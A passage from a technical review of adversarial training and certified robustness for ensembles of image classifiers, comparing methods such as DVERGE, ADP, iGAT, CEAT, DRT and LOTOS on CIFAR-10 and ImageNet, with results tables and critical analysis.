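Adversarial training generates adversarial examples at every training step. With an ensemble, one can attack each member separately and train it on its own examples, or attack the combined output and train all members on the same examples. Both methods take about the same compute, because each PGD step requires one forward and one backward pass through every member.

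Adversarial training with attacks on each member aims to make every member robust by itself. This is enough to protect an ensemble that averages probabilities, because if every member gives the true class a probability above one half under any permitted perturbation, so does the average. It isn't necessary, though, since the ensemble can still be correct when one member fails if the others outweigh it. Training with attacks on the combined output aims only to keep the ensemble's prediction correct, which is a weaker requirement.

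Another original worked example, using the linear members from earlier, shows what each choice leaves out. It has three members with perpendicular gradients of length 1, an ensemble that averages their scores, and a perturbation of total length ε.

| Target of the attack | Fall in member A's margin | Fall in B's and C's margins | Fall in the ensemble's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | ε | 0 | 0.33ε |
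| Combined output | 0.58ε | 0.58ε | 0.58ε |

Training A only on its own attacks exposes it to the perturbations that damage it most, but none of those training images weakens all three members together. The ensemble's attacks do weaken all three, but each is only 58% as damaging to A as A's own worst case, and this figure drops to 35% with eight perpendicular members. Attacks on the combined output therefore become weaker against each member as the members become more diverse.

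Li and colleagues argue for attacking the ensemble's combined output, because attacks on single members ignore the vulnerabilities of the ensemble as a whole. Yang and colleagues found that the better choice depended on the method. Plain adversarial training worked best when they attacked the whole ensemble, while adversarial training with DVERGE worked best when they attacked each member.

### What DVERGE gains and loses

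In the combined method, member i minimizes

$$\lambda \sum_{j \ne i} L_i(x'_j, y_s) \;+\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_i(x_s + \delta, y_s).$$

The first part is DVERGE's loss on images distilled from the other members, and the second is ordinary adversarial training on attacks against member i itself. Yang and colleagues set λ to 1 and made the training attacks with ten steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255. The table gives the percentage accuracy of five-member ensembles on CIFAR-10, with test attacks at ε = 0.03. The white-box attack targeted the ensemble's combined output.

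| Training | Clean | Transfer from ordinary surrogates | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVERGE | 91.9 | 55.0 | 5.2 |
| Adversarial training | 78.6 | 73.8 | 48.5 |
| Both | 83.4 | 76.6 | 42.2 |

Adding DVERGE to adversarial training raises accuracy by 4.8 points on clean images and 2.8 points on transferred attacks, but lowers it by 6.3 points under white-box attack. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the ensemble members' limited capacity. The non-robust features that DVERGE keeps help on clean images, but they use capacity that would otherwise go to robust features.

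Adding diversity training to adversarial training raises accuracy on transferred attacks by less than it raises accuracy on clean images, so the gain on transferred attacks is not evidence of better resistance. Of the images that each ensemble classifies correctly when clean, it still classifies about 94% correctly under transferred attacks after adversarial training alone, and about 92% after both kinds of training. For the white-box attack, the shares are 62% and 51%. These figures assume that an image classified correctly under attack is also classified correctly when clean.

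The result also depends on the perturbation budget ε. The combination has higher white-box accuracy at ε = 0.01 (73.2% against 69.6%), is level at 0.02, and is well behind at 0.05 (17.2% against 26.2%). By 0.07, it has also lost its lead on transferred attacks.

Increasing the ensemble from three members to eight raises the combination's clean accuracy from 81.4% to 85.0% but lowers its accuracy under white-box attack at ε = 0.03 from 44.1% to 40.8%. Each member's DVERGE loss is a sum over all the others, so adding members has the same effect as raising λ. When Yang and colleagues halved λ for the eight-member ensemble, clean accuracy fell and robustness to large perturbations rose.

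Reducing the perturbation budget in adversarial training usually raises clean accuracy and lowers robustness to large perturbations, much as adding DVERGE does. Yang and colleagues compared against adversarial training at a single budget, 8/255, so their results don't show whether DVERGE offers a better trade-off than training with weaker attacks. Their comparison also changes both the training loss and the target of the training attack, so some of the 6.3-point drop could come from no longer training on attacks against the ensemble's combined output.

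### ADP's claimed gain

Pang and colleagues had earlier reported that diversity improves white-box accuracy too. They trained ensembles of three models on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, with perturbation limits drawn at random between 0.01 and 0.05. Adding ADP raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 32.8% to 36.2% under PGD at ε = 0.02, from 27.8% to 34.0% under BIM, and from 32.7% to 38.8% under the momentum attack.

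All three attacks targeted the combined output, but with only ten steps of size ε/10. With the same setting, ADP alone appeared to keep 48% accuracy at ε = 0.01, but stronger attacks reduced it to 0%. Since this setting can overestimate accuracy by 48 points, it provides poor evidence for a gain of 3.4 points. The overestimate should be smaller with adversarial training, because the members have already learned to resist PGD, but ADP's entropy term could still make a short attack less effective.

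In a later experiment with a much stronger attack than Pang and colleagues used, adding ADP to adversarial training no longer showed an advantage. Guo and colleagues trained ensembles of eight ResNet-20s and attacked them with Auto-PGD at ε = 0.03. Adversarial training with ADP kept 44.2% accuracy, while an adversarially trained ensemble with no diversity term, which they included to test their own method, kept 50.8%. The two ensembles may have differed in other training details.

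### Sharing out the ensemble's adversarial examples

Attacking the combined output does not require giving every member the same images. Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, divide them among the members. Their method, interactive global adversarial training (iGAT), fine-tunes an ensemble that another method has already trained. It keeps that method's loss and adds the following steps:

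1. Attack the combined output with PGD.
2. For each adversarial example, rank the members by the probability they give the true class.
3. Pick one member at random, with the chance halving at each rank, and train that member on the example.
4. Whenever the combined output is wrong, penalize the highest probability that any member gives to any class.

With eight members, the top-ranked one gets the example half the time and the lowest-ranked one 0.4% of the time. Each member therefore trains mainly on the hard images that it already handles better than the others.

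The penalty in the last step is $-\log(1 - \max_{i,j} h_i^j)$, where $h_i^j$ is the probability that member j gives to class i. Deng and Mu intend it to weaken the most confident wrong answer, but as written, the maximum includes the true class. If the ensemble is wrong but its most confident member gives the true class a probability of 95%, the penalty lowers that probability.

Deng and Mu applied iGAT to four existing methods, including two not yet described in this report. Synergy-of-experts (SoE) trains the ensemble to rely on its most confident member, and conditional label dependency learning (CLDL) measures diversity from both predictions and gradients. The table gives accuracy in percent under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255, for ensembles that average the probabilities of eight ResNet-20s.

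| Starting method | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after iGAT | CIFAR-100, before | CIFAR-100, after iGAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 35.5 | 40.4 | 17.4 | 17.9 |
| DVERGE | 39.2 | 39.5 | 17.3 | 18.6 |
| SoE | 32.7 | 34.5 | 15.9 | 16.2 |
| CLDL | 37.0 | 37.1 | 15.5 | 14.4 |

The starting ensembles must already include adversarial training, because ADP and DVERGE keep almost no accuracy at this budget without it. Only ADP on CIFAR-10 gains more than 2 points from iGAT. The advertised improvement of up to 17% is relative. It was measured under 20-step PGD, where iGAT raised ADP's accuracy by 6.6 points, from 39.6% to 46.3%.

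The main results do not include a plain adversarially trained ensemble, so they do not measure the gain over one. The ablation, which uses ADP and 20-step PGD, comes close to that comparison. Assigning the adversarial examples to members at random gave 42.6%, and assigning them to the members that handled them worst gave 41.3%. Random assignment thus accounts for about 3 points of the 6.6-point gain, and the choice of member accounts for the rest. The ablation does not test the most informative alternative, training every member on every example, as ordinary ensemble adversarial training does.

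Reported results also conflict seriously on how robust iGAT is. Guo and colleagues tested iGAT with ADP on eight ResNet-20s and measured 12.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, not 40.4%. Their perturbation budget of 0.03 was slightly smaller than 8/255, which should have raised accuracy. The aggregation rule may explain some of the difference, since Guo and colleagues define their ensembles by averaging logits. They also trained their own iGAT ensemble, perhaps with settings that suited the method badly. Deng and Mu have released their trained models, so attacking those models could resolve the conflict.

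### Diversity on adversarial predictions

ADP makes ensemble members disagree about the incorrect classes on clean images, but this disagreement matters only on attacked images. Guo and colleagues' method, AdvEOAP (adversarial ensemble training with orthogonal adversarial predictions), applies ADP's two terms to adversarial images instead. They derived it from their decomposition of the ensemble's adversarial loss.

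At each step, training runs PGD against every member separately. This gives member j its own perturbation $\delta_j$ and a prediction $p^j(x + \delta_j)$. The loss is the members' ordinary adversarial loss minus a multiple of

$$H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_j p^j(x+\delta_j)\Big) + \alpha \log\det(A^\top A),$$

where the columns of A are the rescaled wrong-class probabilities from those predictions. As in ADP, the entropy spreads the average over the wrong classes and the determinant pushes the members toward different ones.

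The weakness of this loss is that each member's prediction comes from a different image. Even if member A's errors on $x + \delta_1$ are perpendicular to member B's errors on $x + \delta_2$, another perturbation can still make both predict the same wrong class. A real attacker submits one image to all the members and will search for such a perturbation, so the failure that matters is a shared error on the same image, which the loss discourages only indirectly.

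On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.03, the ensemble of eight ResNet-20s kept 52.0% accuracy under Auto-PGD, 47.9% under AutoAttack, and 48.3% under MORA, which reweights the members' gradients to fool the combined output. Without the diversity terms, it kept 50.8% under Auto-PGD, so the terms added 1.2 points. They added 1.4 points on MNIST and 1.2 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images.

This is the cleanest evidence that diversity can add something to adversarial training, because the two ensembles have the same members and the same kind of training attack, and the diversity terms lengthen a pass through the data only from 123.8 to 125.5 seconds. However, Guo and colleagues compared the two only under Auto-PGD, and AutoAttack found adversarial examples for another 4% of images on the full method. If AutoAttack found fewer extra examples on the plain ensemble, the 1.2-point gain could disappear.

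### Weighting images by disagreement

Li and colleagues' collaborative ensemble adversarial training (CEAT) uses the existing disagreements among an ensemble's members without trying to create more. In an ensemble of A, B and C, A can seldom change the result when B and C are both right or both wrong about an image, but it has something like a deciding vote when only one of them is right. A's training should therefore concentrate on the images that only one of the other two gets right.

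CEAT attacks the combined output and trains all three members on the resulting images, with ordinary cross-entropy and an extra penalty. For member A the penalty is

$$e^{\mu\,|h_B - h_C|}\;\big|f_A(\tilde x) - f_A(x)\big|^2,$$

where $\tilde x$ is the adversarial version of x, $f_A$ is A's output, and $h_B$ and $h_C$ are the probabilities that B and C give the true class on $\tilde x$. The squared difference makes A respond to the two versions in the same way. The exponential sets the weight, which is 1 when B and C agree exactly. With μ = 5, it is about 55 when one gives the true class 0.9 and the other 0.1. A similar penalty, with its own constant λ, ties A's output on the clean image to the correct label.

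The table gives the accuracy (%) of three ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10, starting from plain ensemble adversarial training. The attack is 20-step PGD at ε = 0.031.

| Added to plain ensemble adversarial training | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.5 | 56.4 |
| Adversarial penalty, all images weighted equally | 83.1 | 59.7 |
| Adversarial penalty, weighted by disagreement | 84.0 | 60.5 |
| Both penalties, all images weighted equally | 85.3 | 58.4 |
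| Both penalties, weighted by disagreement (CEAT) | 85.7 | 59.3 |

CEAT gains 2.9 points, but the disagreement weights account for only about 0.8 of them. The rest comes from penalties that compare one member's outputs with each other or with the label, and these penalties could just as well be used to train a single network.

CEAT kept 51.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, but Li and colleagues give no AutoAttack figure for the plain ensemble. They found that raising μ improved accuracy under PGD but slightly reduced it under AutoAttack, so a comparison under PGD alone may overstate the benefit of the adversarial penalty.

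### Ensembles with no diversity term

Li and colleagues also tested adversarially trained versions of six earlier methods, and the plain ensemble in the first row of that ablation beat all of them under PGD. This result deserves more attention than the paper gives it. The next table adds the results for those methods, again for three ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10. FASTEN is a 2023 method designed to make ensemble training faster. The last column shows accuracy after adding CEAT's weighted penalties to each method.

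| Diversity method | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with CEAT's penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAL | 42.6 | 34.7 | 44.2 |
| TRS | 45.7 | 39.1 | 45.7 |
| ADP | 46.0 | 36.1 | 43.0 |
| DVERGE | 48.7 | 44.3 | 47.3 |
| LAFED | 49.2 | 46.0 | 48.4 |
| FASTEN | 51.4 | 47.7 | 48.6 |
| None | 56.4 | not reported | 51.8 |

CEAT's penalties improved every method under AutoAttack, but they worked best on the ensemble with no other diversity method, which reached 51.8%. If the earlier methods added robustness of their own, at least some of them should have scored higher than that.

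Some of the gap may come from the training setup. Li and colleagues trained GAL, TRS and ADP with Adam, a different optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) from the one they used for CEAT. They suggest that these methods do worse because their members share one optimizer, but this is doubtful, since Adam scales the update for each weight separately and the members have no weights in common. The choice of Adam itself could matter, but it can't explain the results for DVERGE, LAFED and FASTEN, which used the same optimizer settings as CEAT. Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, which would have benefited the plain ensemble here.

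Even so, the pattern appears in three separate sets of experiments. DVERGE lowered white-box accuracy at ε = 0.03 in Yang and colleagues' tests, and Guo and colleagues' plain ensemble beat adversarially trained ADP by 6.6 points. Yang and colleagues' point about capacity is a plausible explanation. A ResNet-20 is small and already struggles to learn robust features, so a second objective leaves less capacity for the first.

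The training recipe also seems to matter more than the diversity method. A plain adversarially trained ensemble of three ResNet-20s kept 48.2% accuracy in Yang and colleagues' white-box test and 56.4% in Li and colleagues' test, at nearly the same perturbation budget. Yang and colleagues used a stronger attack, with 50 steps and five random starts, which explains some of the difference. But the 8-point gap is larger than any of these methods' gains under PGD over their own adversarially trained baselines, so comparing a new method with a baseline number copied from another paper would mean very little.

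### One larger network

An ensemble of eight also has eight times the weights of one member and takes about eight times as much computation to train and run. It should beat a single network of the same total size; otherwise, the single network would be a better use of the extra capacity. For example, a ResNet-20 has about 0.27 million weights, so eight have about 2.2 million. A single ResNet-20 with 2.8 times as many channels in each layer would have about the same number of weights and need about the same computation for each PGD step. None of the main comparisons in these papers includes such a network, so it is unknown whether their ensembles would still show gains over one.

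Deng and Mu's theory also leaves the question open. They prove that, under certain assumptions, combining the outputs of two simple fully connected networks gives fewer errors on average than using one network. But each of the two is as large as the single network, so the ensemble has twice as many weights. The theorem also covers pairs of similar images from different classes in a fixed dataset, rather than images that an attacker has searched for.

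Some indirect evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who raised white-box accuracy at ε = 0.03 from 48.2% to 48.9% by going from three adversarially trained members to eight. That is a very small gain for 2.7 times as many weights. CEAT did better, gaining 1.4 points under AutoAttack when Li and colleagues added a fourth ResNet-20.

Li and colleagues also tried CEAT on an ensemble of three networks of different depths (a ResNet-20, a ResNet-26 and a ResNet-32). Together these have about 1.1 million weights, nearly the same as four ResNet-20s. Under AutoAttack, the mixed ensemble kept 52.8% accuracy and the four ResNet-20s kept 53.2%, so at nearly equal total size it made almost no difference whether the weights went into more members or deeper ones. This is one experiment over a narrow range, and it did not include a single network with all the weights.

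Mohajer Hamidi and Ye (2024), in *Adversarial Training via Adaptive Knowledge Amalgamation of an Ensemble of Teachers*, use an ensemble only during training. They note that larger models are generally more robust but need too many computing resources for small devices. Their method trains three large networks on different adversarial versions of each image, combines their logits, and trains one small network to reproduce the combined logits. The attack that generates these versions includes a repulsion term, which keeps the perturbations from all becoming similar.

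Variety among the training attacks was essential. When Mohajer Hamidi and Ye made the training images with ordinary PGD instead, the best small network kept 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with up to 52.6% for an existing method of copying robust networks. Diverse training attacks may therefore be useful even when the final classifier is a single network.

In another version, three networks of equal size learn from their combined output, and any one of them can then be used alone. Mohajer Hamidi and Ye report that these single networks were more robust than whole ensembles trained with standard adversarial methods. If that holds up, one network can provide much of an ensemble's benefit without running every member on every image. However, they didn't use AutoAttack for this comparison, and the single networks had a more elaborate training method than the ensembles.

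The best single networks are also far more robust than any of these ensembles. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defenses by their accuracy under AutoAttack, single networks had passed 70% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 by 2024, while the highest figure among these ensembles is CEAT's 53.2%. The leading networks are many times larger than eight ResNet-20s and train on large numbers of generated images, so the gap is weak evidence against ensembling itself. However, a gain of one to three points on an ensemble of very small networks may not carry over to the strongest models.

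## Robustness guarantees for ensembles

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, as ADP's fall from 48% to 0% showed. A certificate is a proof that, for a particular image, no perturbation shorter than some radius changes the classifier's prediction, even one from an attack not yet invented. Certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test images that a classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r, is therefore a lower bound. The TRS bounds limit transfer between members but do not certify the ensemble's combined output.

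### From certified members to a certified ensemble

An easy way to certify a majority vote is to prove that more than half of its members keep the right answer within some radius, since the vote then does too. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) points out that this method can badly understate robustness when the members' weaknesses lie in different places. For example, the three perpendicular linear members from earlier each have a certified radius of m, so counting members certifies the vote only up to m, although an attacker needs a perturbation of length 1.41m to change it.

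Other ways of combining certified members can produce a false certificate. A cascade runs its members in order and returns the first certified prediction. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, 2022) showed that the usual certificate for a cascade is unsound. Suppose the first member cannot certify its prediction for an image and the second certifies "dog". On a slightly different image, the first member might certify "cat", and the cascade would then return "cat". The second member's certificate is valid for its own predictions, but it does not guarantee that the cascade will use that member on nearby images.

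An averaging ensemble can also give its members different weights. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) picks the weights that maximize a lower bound on the ensemble's margin. Its ensemble of small CIFAR-10 networks, 10 MB in total, had a lower verified error (the share of images without a correct, certified answer) than an earlier 40 MB network. This is a rare case of an ensemble beating a larger single network, although the two differed in more than size. With five members of the same design, the best weights were all close to one fifth, so optimizing them made little difference.

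### Smoothing the whole ensemble

Most certificates for larger networks come from randomized smoothing. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common class. If a noisy copy gets that class with probability p, above one half, the prediction cannot change within an L2 radius of

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

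where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. At σ = 0.5, for example, p = 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64 and p = 0.99 gives 1.16.

Since p is unknown, evaluators typically classify 100,000 noisy copies and use a lower limit on p that holds with 99.9% confidence. Even if every copy gets the same class, the radius is then at most about 3.8σ. A larger radius therefore needs more noise, which lowers accuracy. A single CIFAR-10 network in the experiments below classified 78.9% of images correctly at σ = 0.25 and 48.9% at σ = 1.

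The usual way to smooth an ensemble is to combine the members' outputs on each noisy copy and then count the results. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2022) explains that combining the members reduces the variance of the prediction under noise, which raises p and therefore the certified radius. If three members each misclassify 20% of the noisy copies independently, a vote misclassifies 10.4%, as calculated earlier, so the radius rises from 0.84σ to 1.26σ. Independence under random noise matters here because the smoothed classifier's answer is a count over random noise, which an unsmoothed vote is not.

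Real members make many of the same mistakes, so they gain less. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, found that going from one smoothed CIFAR-10 network to three raised certified accuracy at radius 1.5 only from 21.9% to 24.2%. (This is a different Yang from the lead author of DVERGE.)

### How gradients and margins enter the bound

Yang and colleagues then asked what would make an ensemble's certified radius larger. Take an image that the ensemble classifies correctly, and one wrong class. Each member has a margin, which is its probability for the true class minus its probability for the wrong one. Write $\bar m$ for the average margin and $\bar g$ for the average of the margins' gradients. If each member is β-smooth, as in the TRS bounds but with its outputs in place of its loss, the ensemble is robust within an L2 radius r whenever

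$$\|\bar g\|_2 \le \frac{\bar m}{r} - \beta r$$

for every wrong class. Conversely, a robust ensemble must satisfy the same inequality with $+\beta r$ in place of $-\beta r$.

When β = 0 the two conditions coincide, and the radius is $\bar m / \|\bar g\|_2$, the same distance as in the linear examples. A larger margin increases it directly. Diverse gradients increase it by partly canceling, which makes the average gradient shorter. For two members that are each robust to radius r and have equal margins, Yang and colleagues derive a guaranteed ensemble radius of

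$$r \cdot \frac{1-\Delta}{1+\Delta}\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\cos\theta}},$$

where cos θ is the largest cosine between their margin gradients for any wrong class, and Δ is roughly $\beta r^2$ divided by the margin. With perpendicular gradients and Δ close to zero, the guarantee is 1.41r. Once Δ passes about 0.17, it falls below r and the theorem no longer promises any gain.

Yang and colleagues describe diverse gradients and large margins as sufficient and necessary for a certifiably robust ensemble, but their condition does not require diversity. It requires the average of the members' gradients to be small, which can also happen when each member's gradient is small, as with three copies of one robust network.

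The theorem is also of little use for computing certificates. Ordinary networks have a large β, so the theorem certifies almost nothing for them. Averaging a member's probabilities over Gaussian noise brings β down to $2/\sigma^2$, but the sufficient condition still can't hold at radii beyond 0.71σ, since the margin is at most 1 and the gradient's length is at least 0. Computing the gradient accurately enough would also take too many samples. The theorem therefore only motivates the training method, and the published radii come from ordinary randomized smoothing of the whole ensemble.

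### Diversity-regularized training

Diversity-regularized training (DRT) adds two penalties for each pair of members:

- The gradient diversity loss is $\|g_i + g_j\|_2$, the length of the sum of the two members' margin gradients. Each margin compares the true class with that member's own second choice.
- The confidence margin loss is the negative of the sum of the two margins, so training makes them larger.

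Training computes both losses on noisy images, and only for pairs of members that both classify the noisy image correctly. GAL penalizes the cosine between two gradients, which ignores their lengths, whereas the gradient diversity loss falls if the gradients point in opposite directions or get shorter. In that respect, it combines the two penalties in TRS.

The table gives certified accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 at different L2 radii. The networks are ResNet-110s, and the ensembles average three members' probabilities. "Noise" means the members trained on noisy images. SmoothAdv adds adversarial training aimed at the smoothed network, and MACER trains a single network to have a large certified radius.

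| Training | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, noise | 78.9 | 47.4 | 23.1 | 13.6 | 7.3 |
| Three networks, noise | 80.8 | 53.6 | 29.2 | 15.9 | 8.9 |
| Three networks, noise and DRT | 81.5 | 57.9 | 34.2 | 24.9 | 16.4 |
| One network, SmoothAdv | 68.9 | 54.4 | 34.8 | 21.9 | 15.7 |
| Three networks, SmoothAdv | 71.8 | 57.8 | 36.2 | 24.2 | 16.0 |
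| Three networks, SmoothAdv and DRT | 72.6 | 60.2 | 39.5 | 30.3 | 20.3 |
| One network, MACER | 79.5 | 55.6 | 35.0 | 23.4 | 17.5 |

At radius 1.5, the best DRT ensemble beats one SmoothAdv network by 8.4 points. Using three networks accounts for 2.3 of these and DRT for the other 6.1.

Each figure is the best result at that radius among several trained models, so no single ensemble achieves a whole row. The ensemble with 30.3% at radius 1.5 has 56.4% at radius 0, not 72.6%. A plain SmoothAdv ensemble with the same noise has 61.1% at radius 0, so DRT's 6.1-point gain at radius 1.5 comes with a 4.7-point loss on clean images. The loss is much larger with noise-trained members. The DRT ensemble with 24.9% at radius 1.5 has 51.2% at radius 0, compared with 69.4% for a plain ensemble at the same noise level.

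A better-trained single network can also achieve much of the gain. MACER comes within 1.5 points of the noise-trained DRT ensemble at radius 1.5 and beats it at 2.0. Yang and colleagues did not report an ensemble of MACER networks, so it isn't clear whether DRT would improve one.

On ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, DRT raised the SmoothAdv ensemble's certified accuracy from 28.2% to 30.4% at radius 2.0, but lowered it from 50.2% to 46.6% at radius 0.5 and from 55.2% to 49.8% at radius 0. The ensemble thus gained larger certified radii on some images but lost correct answers on others.

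The gradient loss helped more than the margin loss when each was used alone. At radius 1.5, the noise-trained CIFAR-10 ensemble's 15.9% rose to 17.2% with the margin loss alone, 20.2% with the gradient loss alone, and 24.9% with both. Yang and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that individual members of DRT ensembles were more robust than members of other ensembles. This is less surprising given that the gradient loss rewards short gradients. As with TRS and DVERGE, some of the apparent benefit of diversity probably comes from stronger members.

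Yang and colleagues also adapted ADP and GAL to this setting. DRT's certified accuracy at large radii was 6 to 10 points higher than that of the adapted methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### When averaging shrinks the certificate

Petrov, Eiras and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying Ensembles*, are less optimistic about combining members that are already robust. In the simplest version of their analysis, every member has the same Lipschitz constant L, the most that its probability for any class can change per unit of distance. If the member's top two classes are d apart, the certified radius is

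$$r = \frac{d}{2L},$$

because an attacker has to close the gap, and each of the two probabilities can cover at most L per unit of distance. The average of several such members has the same limit L, so the size of the ensemble's certificate depends only on its gap.

The following cases use made-up probabilities for three classes, A, B and C, with two members and L = 1.

| Members' preferences | Member 1 (A, B, C) | Member 2 (A, B, C) | Average (A, B, C) | Members' radii | Ensemble's radius |
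|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same first and second choices | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Same first choice, different second | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.6, 0, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.2 |
| First and second choices swapped | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.3, 0.7, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0 |
| Different first choices, same second | 0.51, 0.49, 0 | 0, 0.49, 0.51 | 0.255, 0.49, 0.255 | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.12 |

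When the members agree on the top two classes, the ensemble's gap is the average of their gaps, so its radius lies between their smallest and largest radii. If they agree only on the top class, the ensemble's radius can exceed both members' radii. If they disagree on the top class, the ensemble's radius can drop to zero even though each member has a certificate. In the last row, the ensemble has a much larger radius than either member, but for a class that neither member chose.

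Petrov and colleagues prove that when all members of an ensemble agree on the top class, the ensemble's certificate is never smaller than that of its worst member. In the simple version, this is because the average gap between the top class and any other class is at least as large as the smallest gap among the members. The ensemble is also no more accurate than its members in this case, because averaging leaves every prediction unchanged.

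They also prove a limit on the improvement. With K classes and a best member whose gap is d, the ensemble's gap is at most

$$d + (1-d)\left(\frac12 - \frac{1}{2(K-1)}\right).$$

Averaging can help most when the members have small gaps. With ten classes, it could raise a best gap of 0.2 to 0.56, but a best gap of 0.9 only to 0.94.

ADP trains for the arrangement in the second row of the table, and Petrov and colleagues see their theory as justifying it. However, the argument needs a known, small L. ADP does not limit how fast its members' probabilities change, so its large gaps on clean images did not give a useful radius.

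In practice, Petrov and colleagues rarely saw ensembling improve certificates. They smoothed six ResNet-20s individually, averaged their probabilities, and checked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at each of three noise levels. The ensemble never had a larger certificate than its best member, and on 3% to 4% of images it had a smaller one than its worst member. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNet-50s had a larger certificate than its best member on 7 of 500 images and a smaller one than its worst member on about 10%. Even compared with one fixed member, the ensemble had the larger certificate on fewer than half of the images.

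This conflicts less with the DRT results than it seems. Petrov and colleagues measured how far an input can be perturbed without changing the prediction, even if that prediction is wrong, while certified accuracy counts only correct predictions. An ensemble can therefore have a smaller average radius and still be right more often.

The order of smoothing and averaging also affects the certified radius. Smoothing each member first gives a Lipschitz constant of $L = \sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$, so the radius d/(2L), where d is the gap between the top two class probabilities, can't exceed 0.63σ. If those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the certified radius is 0.50σ. Smoothing the whole ensemble instead gives 1.28σ for the same top-class probability.

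A single L also does not account for partial cancellation between members' gradients, which produces the gain in the DRT theory. Petrov and colleagues have a more detailed version that includes the gradients' directions, and they acknowledge that methods not based on these limits might certify more.

### Bounded sensitivity and transfer

Limiting L in every member can give each one a larger certificate, but it also makes attacks transfer more between members. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny measured this effect by limiting each layer's spectral norm, which is the most the layer can stretch any input.

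The proposed explanation has two parts. First, if two models' losses change by at most L per unit of distance, then under an attack of length ε on the first model, their average losses differ by at most 2Lε plus the difference on clean images. A smaller L lowers this limit, so the two losses must stay closer together. This doesn't prove that transfer rises, because a small L also keeps both losses near their clean values, where the attack may fool neither model. Second, limiting the layers leaves fewer ways to fit the data, so separately trained models are more likely to end up alike.

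*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) treats the same effect as an advantage in a different task, removing the influence of training data from a model. The method fine-tunes the model on adversarial examples and works better if those examples transfer to a model retrained without that data.

For ensembles, LOTOS keeps the limit on each layer and discourages corresponding layers in different members from stretching the same directions. Every linear layer has an input direction that it stretches most, called its top singular vector. For members F and G, training does the following at each chosen layer:

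1. It finds the top singular vector of each member's layer.
2. It feeds F's vector to G's layer and G's vector to F's.
3. It penalizes the length of each output above an allowed maximum.

If the allowed maximum is zero, the penalty is zero only when each layer maps to zero the direction that the other stretches most. A larger maximum leaves the individual members more robust but lets attacks transfer more.

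Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny proves, for simple convolutions, that penalizing the top direction also restrains the next few. In experiments, using 15 directions instead of one lowered the transfer rate by less than one percentage point. Applying the penalty to only the first layer also worked. This keeps the added computation low and lets the ensemble include models with different architectures, since their first layers all receive the same image.

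The table gives percent accuracy for ensembles of three under transferred attacks. The surrogates included ordinary and norm-limited networks. DLA is another image network.

| Members and dataset | Ordinary | Spectral norm limited to 1 | LOTOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 30.3 | 35.2 | 36.3 |
| DLA, CIFAR-10 | 26.7 | 32.8 | 34.5 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 15.2 | 18.9 | 20.2 |
| DLA, CIFAR-100 | 16.5 | 19.4 | 21.0 |

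The advertised 6-point gain is the difference between the first and last columns for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Limiting the norm accounts for 4.9 of those points, and the new penalty accounts for the other 1.1, which is close to the variation between runs.

The LOTOS penalty helped much more in larger ensembles. In a separate test, going from three members to nine raised accuracy from 32.2% to 45.1% with LOTOS, but only from 26.4% to 27.5% with the norm limit alone. A single norm-limited network had 26.2% accuracy, so adding more of them without the penalty barely helped.

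Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny also combined LOTOS with TRS. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 ensemble's robust accuracy rose from 30.8% with TRS to 35.9% with the norm limit added and 41.5% with full LOTOS, while clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 92.7%. TRS alone helped surprisingly little, since the ordinary ensemble in the table already had 30.3%. This TRS ensemble's clean accuracy was also far above the 86.7% in *TRS*, so its smoothness penalty may have been too weak to have much effect.

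All of these results are for particular transferred attacks and are not certificates, even though LOTOS limits every layer. With a limit of 1 per layer, a ResNet-18 still has a worst-case Lipschitz constant of 256, because each of its eight blocks adds its input to its output and can therefore double a change. The formula d/(2L) would then certify a radius of at most 0.002. Perpendicular directions do not prevent a joint attack either, as the linear examples showed.

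### Certified gains and claimed gains

The gains in certified accuracy are far smaller than those once claimed for diversity training. The table compares ensembles on CIFAR-10. Each has three members, except GAL, which has five. The baseline is an ordinary ensemble for the first four rows and a plain SmoothAdv ensemble for the rest.

| Method | What it was measured against | Norm and budget | Baseline (%) | With diversity training (%) |
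|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 10-step white-box PGD | Per pixel, 0.01 | 23.4 | 48.4 (later 0) |
| GAL | Transferred momentum attack | Per pixel, 0.03 | 10.2 | 50.0 |
| DVERGE | Transferred attacks | Per pixel, 0.03 | 0.0 | 51.0 |
| DVERGE | 50-step white-box PGD | Per pixel, 0.03 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
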